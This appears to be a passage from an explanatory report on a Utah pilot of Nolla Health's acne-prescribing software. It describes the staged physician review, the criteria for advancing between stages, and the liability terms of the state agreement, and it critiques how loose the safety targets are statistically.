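| 1 | first 100 | two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | up to 500 | a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | later patients | a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

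To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The earlier renewal pilot has a similar design. Its physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software may act alone, and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The acne pilot routinely gives a physician the chance to stop a prescription only in its first stage. Later reviews can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment. Patients can message a physician at any time, but this helps only if they suspect a problem.

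The safety targets are also weaker than they sound. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A target of 95% agreement allows five disagreements in every 100 cases, and all five could be missed contraindications. In the third stage, a contraindicated prescription that causes no reported side effect has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. The remaining risk is probably small for mild acne and a short list of skin treatments, but the same targets would be far too loose for blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy.

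The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm from the software's output, so a patient harmed by a contraindicated drug can still seek compensation. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement of the technology.
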